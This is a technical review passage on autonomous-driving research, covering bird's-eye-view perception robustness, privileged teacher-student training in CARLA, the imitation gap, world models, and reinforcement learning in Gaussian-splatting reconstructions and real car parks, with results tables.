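*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 perception models on artificially damaged nuScenes images. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, mostly covers object detection but includes a Cross-View Transformer that maps vehicles. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on other map-drawing networks and added a repair method. The table shows vehicle IoU averaged over three levels of damage. The two studies used different levels,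 so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Network | Normal | Fog | Snow | Dark | Lost cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-View Transformer (RoboBEV) | 0.348 | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.330 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Simple-BEV | 0.557 | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| BEVFormer | 0.467 | 0.253 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot with repair | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.284 | 0.283 |
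| BEVFormer with repair | 0.470 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.397 |

Snow roughly halved the Cross-View Transformer's IoU, and every unrepaired network in Zhuo's tests lost at least 40% of its score in nearly every condition. In RoboBEV, detectors that estimate distances explicitly tended to lose more than those that don't, because their distance estimates worsened in snow and darkness. Zhuo's results only partly fit this pattern. Lift-Splat-Shoot lost more than BEVFormer, but Simple-BEV, which doesn't estimate distances, lost about as much as Lift-Splat-Shoot. Simple-BEV's normal score of 0.557 is also the score Harley and colleagues reported for cameras plus radar, so it's unclear whether Zhuo's Simple-BEV results are for a camera-only network.

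The repair method predicts the current grid of features from the previous grid and the car's own movement, then uses this prediction to pick out consistent information in the damaged images. Zhuo and colleagues trained it with fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack, and it also worked in snow and darkness. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, the repaired score was almost identical in all four conditions, which suggests that most of the map came from the prediction. The prediction alone scored 0.267 on average in the conditions used for training. Prediction works well for a parked van, but a child who has just run into the road isn't in the previous grid, so the method has to rely on the damaged images to detect the child.

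When a camera fails completely, a network may fill in the missing part of the map with a guess. When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera's image, their network extended the lane and the drivable road into the area no longer in view. Such guesses are often sensible, but a policy trained on perfect maps would act as if they were always correct. Philion and Fidler also found that leaving out one random camera in each training example improved the map even when all six cameras worked. Harley and colleagues found that it made the map worse, by 0.01, perhaps because they already varied their training data in other ways. *SafeMap* (2025) instead reconstructs the missing camera's features.

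### Changed calibration and new camera positions

Engineers who change a car's cameras may have to retrain the perception network, even if they can keep the map-based driving policy. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) recorded identical CARLA scenes with 14 camera arrangements and tested four object detectors. Three of them failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view differed from training. Training one detector on a mixture of six arrangements helped on average, but on three unseen arrangements it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% below a version trained for each one.

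Errors in a camera's recorded position or angle can make the predicted map less accurate, even if the camera hasn't moved. *MapLightning* (2026) added random errors to the calibration data and tested networks that draw road lines. The score of a network that projects image features onto a grid fell from 26.7 to 12.8 with the largest errors in camera angle, and to 7.5 with the largest errors in position. MapLightning's own network stayed at 35.3 because it doesn't use calibration data. However, the test didn't change the images. A network that doesn't use calibration data has to learn one camera arrangement from its training images, so physically moving a camera could still make its map less accurate.

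These studies scored maps or detections, not driving. IoU predicted driving performance poorly in the experiment by dos Santos's group, so a 50% loss of IoU in snow could have almost any effect on a policy, depending on which objects the network missed. Missing the child in front of the van would matter far more than missing distant parked cars.

### Making a policy cope with an imperfect map

The simplest remedy is to train the policy on predicted maps, so that it learns which parts are reliable. Özsüer's agent with predicted routes was trained this way and learned to drive reasonably well, though far from perfectly. The policy tested by dos Santos and colleagues had trained only on true maps, so it had not learned to handle errors such as a predicted route that ran straight on at a junction. But training on predictions requires CARLA to render images and the perception network to process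 them at every step, which removes much of the speed advantage of maps. A faster option is to add typical mistakes to ground-truth maps, for example by deleting pedestrians or bending the route, but this helps only if the artificial mistakes resemble the real ones.

Another remedy is to give the policy the network's confidence in each part of the map. Suppose the network estimates a 30% chance that a pedestrian is in a cell. The policy receives an empty road if the software draws pedestrians only above 50%, but it can learn to slow down if it receives the 0.3 itself. *ReSMap* (2026) uses a similar idea inside the perception system, computing a confidence for each cell and giving more weight to the more reliable source of features.

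Separate probabilities for each cell still don't show how the cells are related. A value of 0.5 in two places could mean one van in an uncertain position, or two vans that are either both there or both absent. *Variational Inference for Bird's Eye View Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that produces several candidate maps, which can represent these alternatives separately. A policy could then choose an action that is safe in all of them. Both approaches need accurate uncertainty estimates, and a network trained without images of snow may assign high confidence to wrong predictions when it snows.

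Perception and driving can also train together, so that the network learns to avoid the mistakes that matter most for driving. Philion and Fidler built a planner of this kind. It assigns a cost to each cell, adds up the costs along 1,000 typical paths, and gives a path τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(−cost of τ) / Σ exp(−cost of each path).

Training raises the probability of the path closest to the human driver's. The correction passes back through the grid to the image network, so a distance error affects training more if it changes the preferred path. In an open-loop test, the closest path was among the planner's top five in 15.5% of cases, compared with 19.3% for a version that used one lidar scan. The paper reports no comparison with a planner trained in separate stages, so it's unclear how much the joint training helped.

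With reinforcement learning, the reward can replace the human's path. The clearer decoded maps in *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* suggest that this can work, but the paper shows only example images, not IoU scores. Designers can also combine reward with map labels by minimising the driving loss plus λ times the map loss, where λ sets how much map accuracy counts. A high λ makes the network use capacity on map details that don't affect the driving. If λ is too low, the grid can become unreadable, and engineers can no longer check whether the child is on the map.

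## Using the map in training and cameras on the road

A policy can learn with the help of a ground-truth map in the simulator and still drive with cameras alone. Researchers have given the map to a teacher that the camera policy imitates, to a world model that guides the camera policy's own world model, and to the critic that scores the policy's actions during training. The policy has no map on the road, so any benefit has to come from easier or better-directed learning.

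### Learning by Cheating

A camera policy normally has to learn to see and to act at the same time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), who are not the group that designed the roundabout map, separated the two tasks in *Learning by cheating*. A teacher first learns to drive from a ground-truth map, and a student with a single front camera then learns to copy the teacher.

To train the teacher, the researchers recorded four hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, a hand-written program that uses the simulator's state. The teacher received a seven-channel map, the car's speed, and a command such as "turn left", and learned to predict the autopilot's next few positions, called *waypoints*. A conventional controller steered towards them. The researchers also rotated each map by up to 5°, shifted it by up to 1 m, and moved the waypoints to match. This trained the teacher to return to its lane from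 positions the autopilot had never been in. Doing the same for a camera policy would require new images from each position.

The student received a 384 × 160 pixel image, the speed and the command. It marked its waypoints in the image, and a fixed formula projected them onto the road. Training reduced the average distance between the student's waypoints and the teacher's. The student learned first from the autopilot's recordings, then drove by itself in the simulator while the teacher labelled each situation it reached, as in DAgger. For every image, the teacher supplied waypoints for all four commands, so the student also learned what to do if it was told to turn right in the middle of a left turn.

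The table shows how often different versions of the student completed routes without traffic in a new town and new weather.

| Training method | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| Copy the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copy the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copy the teacher, including on the student's own drives | 64% |
| Copy the teacher's waypoints for all commands | 96% |
| Both additions | 100% |

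Putting a map-based teacher between the autopilot and the student didn't help by itself. The teacher became useful because the researchers could query it for any position and command, which they couldn't do with a recording. The 20% for direct copying is a weak baseline, though, because the recordings lacked the disturbances that earlier imitation methods relied on.

Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the map from the camera and driving from the prediction. This method succeeded on only 32% of the same routes, or 62% after they added disturbed driving to the perception network's training data. The predicted maps were good on recorded drives but went wrong in slightly unfamiliar situations, which Özsüer's group later found too. The driving network had trained on predicted maps, so it had seen their usual errors. But the comparison favours the student, because it trained on situations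 from its own drives and the perception network didn't. The perception network also had no built-in camera geometry, unlike most later ones.

### The student in a new town and new weather

The benchmark behind these perfect scores doesn't count collisions or red-light violations as failures. NoCrash is stricter and counts any drive with a substantial collision as a failure. Chen and colleagues ran it in two versions of CARLA. In the older one, where pedestrian control didn't work, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic in a new town and new weather. The newer version changed the graphics and the pedestrians' behaviour. The table shows results from the newer version in the new town, as percentages of successful drives.

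| Traffic | Student, familiar weather | Student, new weather | Teacher, familiar weather | Teacher, new weather | Autopilot, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | 94 | 62 | 95 | 93 | 99 |
| Dense | 51 | 39 | 46 | 45 | 59 |

New weather barely affected the teacher, as expected, since its input is a ground-truth map. The student, however, lost 30 points on empty roads. In the older version of CARLA, the student had lost at most four points in new weather. A camera student's robustness to weather therefore depends heavily on how the simulator renders it.

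The teacher also did worse in the new town. In dense traffic and familiar weather, its success rate fell from 80% in the training town to 46% in the new one. The autopilot, which doesn't learn, fell from 86% to 60%, so much of the teacher's drop probably came from harder routes rather than unfamiliar ones. In familiar weather, the student did about as well as the teacher, so the teacher's driving was the main limit on the student, and improving the teacher was the obvious next step.

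### Roach and its student

A teacher that imitates the autopilot can't be expected to drive better than the autopilot. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Roach by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. After 10 million steps on six CARLA maps, which took less than a week on one GPU, Roach drove better than the autopilot.

Roach's training adds a term to PPO that gives the policy rough guidance after a failure. If a drive ends in a collision, the term pushes the policy's accelerator and brake choices over the last 100 steps, or ten seconds, towards a fixed distribution that favours braking. This distribution averages about −0.43 on a scale from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. If the car got stuck, the term uses the mirror image of this distribution, which favours accelerating. If the car left its route, the term encourages a wider range of steering angles. The agent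 still has to learn from the reward which of these changes help.

The student uses a single front camera and learns from both Roach's drives and its own. It copies more than Roach's chosen action:

- **Action distribution.** Roach outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration. The student learns to match the whole distribution, which shows whether Roach was nearly certain or regarded several actions as acceptable.
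- **Internal features.** Roach's network reduces the map to a short list of numbers before choosing an action. The student's network learns to produce similar numbers from the camera image.
- **Value estimate.** Roach's critic predicts future reward, and the student learns to predict the same figure as a side task.

Copying the features is the part most directly aimed at robustness. Roach's features for a junction are identical in sun and rain, so the student has to learn to ignore the weather to match them. In NoCrash's dense traffic, the student succeeded on 78% of routes in a new town and new weather, twice the 39% in the table. But the two students also differed in their networks and training data, and the CARLA version can have a large effect on scores, as seen earlier, so the gap can't be attributed to the reinforcement-learning teacher alone.

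A teacher like Roach could in principle label real drives too. Zhang and colleagues suggest building its map with object detectors and extra sensors. The labelling can happen after the drive, so the detectors could use the whole recording, including camera frames from a few seconds after the moment being labelled.

### When the student can't see why the teacher braked

A teacher with a ground-truth map may brake for a child hidden behind a parked van. The student receives an instruction to brake and an image of the van, which doesn't show why braking is needed. This mismatch is called the *imitation gap*.

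Suppose a car passes 100 identical vans, and one of them hides a child who is about to run out. The teacher stops at that van and passes the other 99 at 30 km/h. The student sees the same image each time and has to give the same response. If training minimises the average absolute error in speed, the best response is the median, 30 km/h. If it minimises the squared error, the best response is the mean, 29.7 km/h. A student that copies action probabilities would ideally brake 1% of the time. None of these students learns to pass every van at 15 km/h, because the teacher never did.

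A camera policy trained on rewards could learn to slow down. If slowing down loses 1 point and prevents the collision, while hitting the child loses 1,000, then holding speed loses an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points per van, so slowing down is better. More practice with the teacher doesn't solve the problem, because the teacher also uses the hidden information when it labels the student's drives. With few examples, the student may associate the teacher's braking with an accidental cue, such as the colour of the van.

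Copying can also make the student take too many risks. The privileged policy that Yin's group tested in *Pictura* sped up at blind corners when nobody was there, and a student that copied it would learn to speed up at those corners without being able to see whether anyone was there.

The gap comes from the camera's limited field of view as well as from hidden objects. Roach's map covers the area beside and behind the car, while its student has only a forward camera. A cyclist 5 m ahead and 10 m to the right is on the map but outside the image.

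The most direct remedy is to remove from the teacher's map everything that the student's cameras couldn't have recorded. A reinforcement-learning teacher would then sometimes hit children who ran out from behind vans, lose reward, and learn to slow down beside vans. The student could copy this behaviour because the van is in its image. This teacher would probably score lower than one with the full map but be easier to imitate. A teacher that itself learns by imitation would need an expert limited to the same information, because otherwise the expert would sometimes react to things missing from the teacher's map.

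### Paired world models

A camera agent can copy a teacher's model of how traffic develops instead of the teacher's actions. A world model compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of learned numbers, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The policy can then train on drives that the world model predicts. Much of an image, such as the sky, doesn't affect what happens next, so a world model trained on images has to learn which details matter.

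Raw2Drive (2025) trains two world models, a privileged one on maps and object positions from the simulator and another on camera images. According to *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), a guidance mechanism aligns the image-based model's predictions with those of the privileged model. At test time, the agent needs only the image-based model. Khanzada and Kwon call Raw2Drive the first agent trained purely by reinforcement learning to achieve state-of-the-art results on CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0.

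Alignment can't add information that the images lack, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the image-based latent states can still learn to slow down beside vans because doing so increases its reward.

*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Raw2Drive with other models on the 220 Bench2Drive routes. These models include two other camera-based world-model methods, Iso-Dream++ and EponaV2, and the imitation policy TransFuser++.

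| Model | Sensors | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso-Dream++ | Cameras | 44.5 | 16.7% |
| Raw2Drive | Cameras | 71.4 | 50.2% |
| EponaV2 | Cameras | 79.4 | 52.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.9 | 62.6% |
| Crisp-Drive | Cameras | 84.1 | 63.2% |

Raw2Drive scores 27 points more than Iso-Dream++, but the two differ in much more than privileged guidance. Newer camera agents have overtaken Raw2Drive, and Crisp-Drive has about the same success rate as TransFuser++, which also uses lidar.

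Crisp-Drive also uses extra information in training, though it is more limited than a full map. Labels computed from recorded movements mark which road users matter to the car, based on their distance and the time until a possible collision. The world model learns to separate these road users from the rest. Adding this component alone raised the driving score of a basic version from 65.2 to 75.4. Versions with random labels or no labels did worse, so the benefit didn't come only from a larger network.

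The map can also be the world model's training target. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an encoder must turn a lidar scan and images from four cameras into features from which a decoder can draw a top-down semantic map. An SAC policy drives from these features and doesn't need the finished map. The features are close to the bird's-eye-view features that other agents use, and the training target forces the encoder to keep the positions of roads and vehicles but lets it discard their appearance.

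### Privileged rewards and unseen routes

A simulator's exact knowledge can also enter through the reward. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, the teacher receives a detailed reward at every step, calculated from facts such as its distance from the lane centre. The student receives 1 for a successful drive and 0 otherwise. It doesn't copy the teacher's actions, but its world model learns to match the teacher's. One part of the matching loss is

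λ₁‖h_S − h_T‖² + λ₂ KL(q_T ‖ q_S),

where h is the fixed part of the latent state, q is the probability distribution of its random part, and S and T stand for student and teacher. The KL term measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The aim is for the student to learn how driving works without also learning the quirks of a hand-designed reward.

Both agents receive a top-down semantic image from a virtual camera 20 m above the car, so neither is a camera policy in the usual sense. The experiment is still informative about robustness because Khanzada and Kwon tested both agents on unseen routes in the training town. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

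| Task and agent | Training routes | Unseen routes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following, teacher | 69.5% | 40.3% |
| Lane following, student | 92.5% | 49.5% |
| Lane following, no teacher | 0% | 1.2% |
| Overtaking, teacher | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| Overtaking, student | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| Overtaking, no teacher | 0% | 0% |

On unseen routes, the student succeeded at overtaking about 27 times as often as the teacher, but it still failed in 94% of drives. In lane following, the student did better than the teacher on unseen routes but also lost more points, 43 compared with 29. An agent without a teacher reached 45.5% in lane following on unseen routes by using *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a failed drive as a successful drive to wherever the car ended up. The teacher's world model therefore added only about four points over that simpler method in lane following, although hindsight replay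 almost never succeeded at overtaking.

The most striking result is the drop in the teacher's overtaking performance, from 95% on its training routes to almost zero on unseen ones, even though the unseen routes were in the same town, the labels were perfect, and the only other vehicle was a slower car ahead. A top-down semantic view didn't stop the agent from overfitting to its training routes.

### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed streets

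An agent can also avoid the gap between simulated and real images by training in a simulator built from real recordings. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a street as many coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids with soft edges. The software adjusts the ellipsoids until they reproduce the recorded images, then renders the street from new positions.

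To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the ellipsoids that overlap it, from front to back. Ellipsoid i contributes its colour cᵢ multiplied by its opacity αᵢ and by the share of light that the ellipsoids in front let through:

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ Π(1 − αⱼ), with the product taken over every j in front of i.

If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the nearest supplies 60% of the colour and the next supplies 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

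Gao and colleagues started with 2,000 hours of human driving and selected 4,305 short clips of dense, risky traffic. They reconstructed each clip separately, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. The policy receives images from several cameras and converts them into bird's-eye-view features. It trains in three stages:

1. The perception part learns to identify lanes, signals and road users from labelled maps of the recorded drives.
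2. The planning part learns to imitate the human drivers.
3. The policy drives in the reconstructions and improves with PPO, alternating with further imitation of human driving. The perception part stays fixed.

The reward penalises collisions and straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. The group also added training terms that indicate the direction of a better action. After a collision with a vehicle ahead, for example, they raise the probability of braking. These terms were essential. Without them, the policy trained with PPO's usual objective collided in 24.9% of test clips, slightly more than with imitation alone. The terms depend on the simulator's record of where the obstacle was, so this camera policy also benefits from exact knowledge of obstacle positions.

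The next table shows how the mix of reinforcement and imitation steps in the third stage affected the result.

| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Clips with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.238 m |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.274 m |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.257 m |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.323 m |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% | 0.345 m |

Three other imitation models, VAD, GenAD and VADv2, collided in 27.0% to 34.1% of clips. RAD collided in 8.9%, about a third of the lowest of those rates. Comparing RAD with its own imitation-only version is fairer because the network is the same. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of clips with a collision from 77 to 30 out of 337. The group seems to have compared the mixing ratios on the same clips it used for the final test, so the 8.9% is probably a little optimistic.

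A reconstruction is reliable only near the recorded path. If the original car drove straight past a parked van, no image shows the van's far side, and the ellipsoids there may have almost any shape or colour. RAD ends a drive as soon as the car strays too far, partly because the images become noisy. The policy therefore gets little practice at recovering from large errors, and it may lose reward for a wide swerve that would avoid hitting a child. Gao's group also reports weaknesses in rendering pedestrians, whose bodies change shape, and dimly lit scenes. Other road users replay their recorded movements, as in the tests by Osiński's group. The evaluation took place entirely in reconstructions.

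### From reconstructions to real car parks

Parking avoids several of these problems, because the car moves slowly, the scene is small and most objects stand still. In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scanned five car parks with a handheld camera and lidar, recording each scene from more viewpoints than a passing car can. Scanning and reconstructing an underground car park with about 100 spaces takes 10 to 15 minutes.

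REAP trains with SAC, giving the actor images from cameras around the car and the critic ground-truth bird's-eye-view maps of obstacles and parking spaces. The real car needs only the actor. This setup largely avoids the imitation gap, because the critic supplies scores instead of actions to copy. In the 100-van example, the critic would give holding speed a very low score when a child was hidden and a good score otherwise. The actor can't tell these cases apart, so it learns from the average score, which favours slowing down.

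The actor also copies a hand-written path planner early in training, and its network learns to predict maps of obstacles and parking spaces as extra tasks. Without these tasks, its success rate in simulation fell from 83.5% to 23.0%. In the same tests, an SAC planner that drove from maps predicted by the same pretrained perception network parked successfully in 73.0% of attempts. So training perception and driving together seems to have helped, although the training procedures also differed in other ways.

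The group then trained the policy in three kinds of simulator and tested each version in 20 attempts with a real car.

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success in the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| Surfaces reconstructed as a mesh | 76.0% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 70% |

All three versions had similar success rates in simulation, so simulated success was a poor guide to real performance. The CARLA version failed every time on the real car, even though its critic had also learned from perfect maps. Training with this privileged information did not close the gap between CARLA's images and real ones.

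In a larger real-car test, REAP succeeded in 65% to 85% of attempts at four ordinary car parks and 55% in a mechanical parking slot that left about 10 cm on each side of the car. With 20 attempts per site, each figure could easily be off by 20 points. The test sites appear to be the ones the group had reconstructed for training, so the results show transfer from simulation to reality but not to unfamiliar places.

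*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from REAP's trained policy and added human corrections. When the policy fails in the simulator, the software returns the car to an earlier position and a person steers it into the space. Training then samples each failed attempt together with its correction. This raised the success rate in 200 simulated attempts from 68.5% to 88.0%. In the real car, ParkingWorld succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and REAP in 11. The difference is promising, but there were too few attempts to be sure of it. The person giving corrections watches a bird's-eye view of the car park, so a small imitation gap could return if they steer around something the car's cameras can't see.
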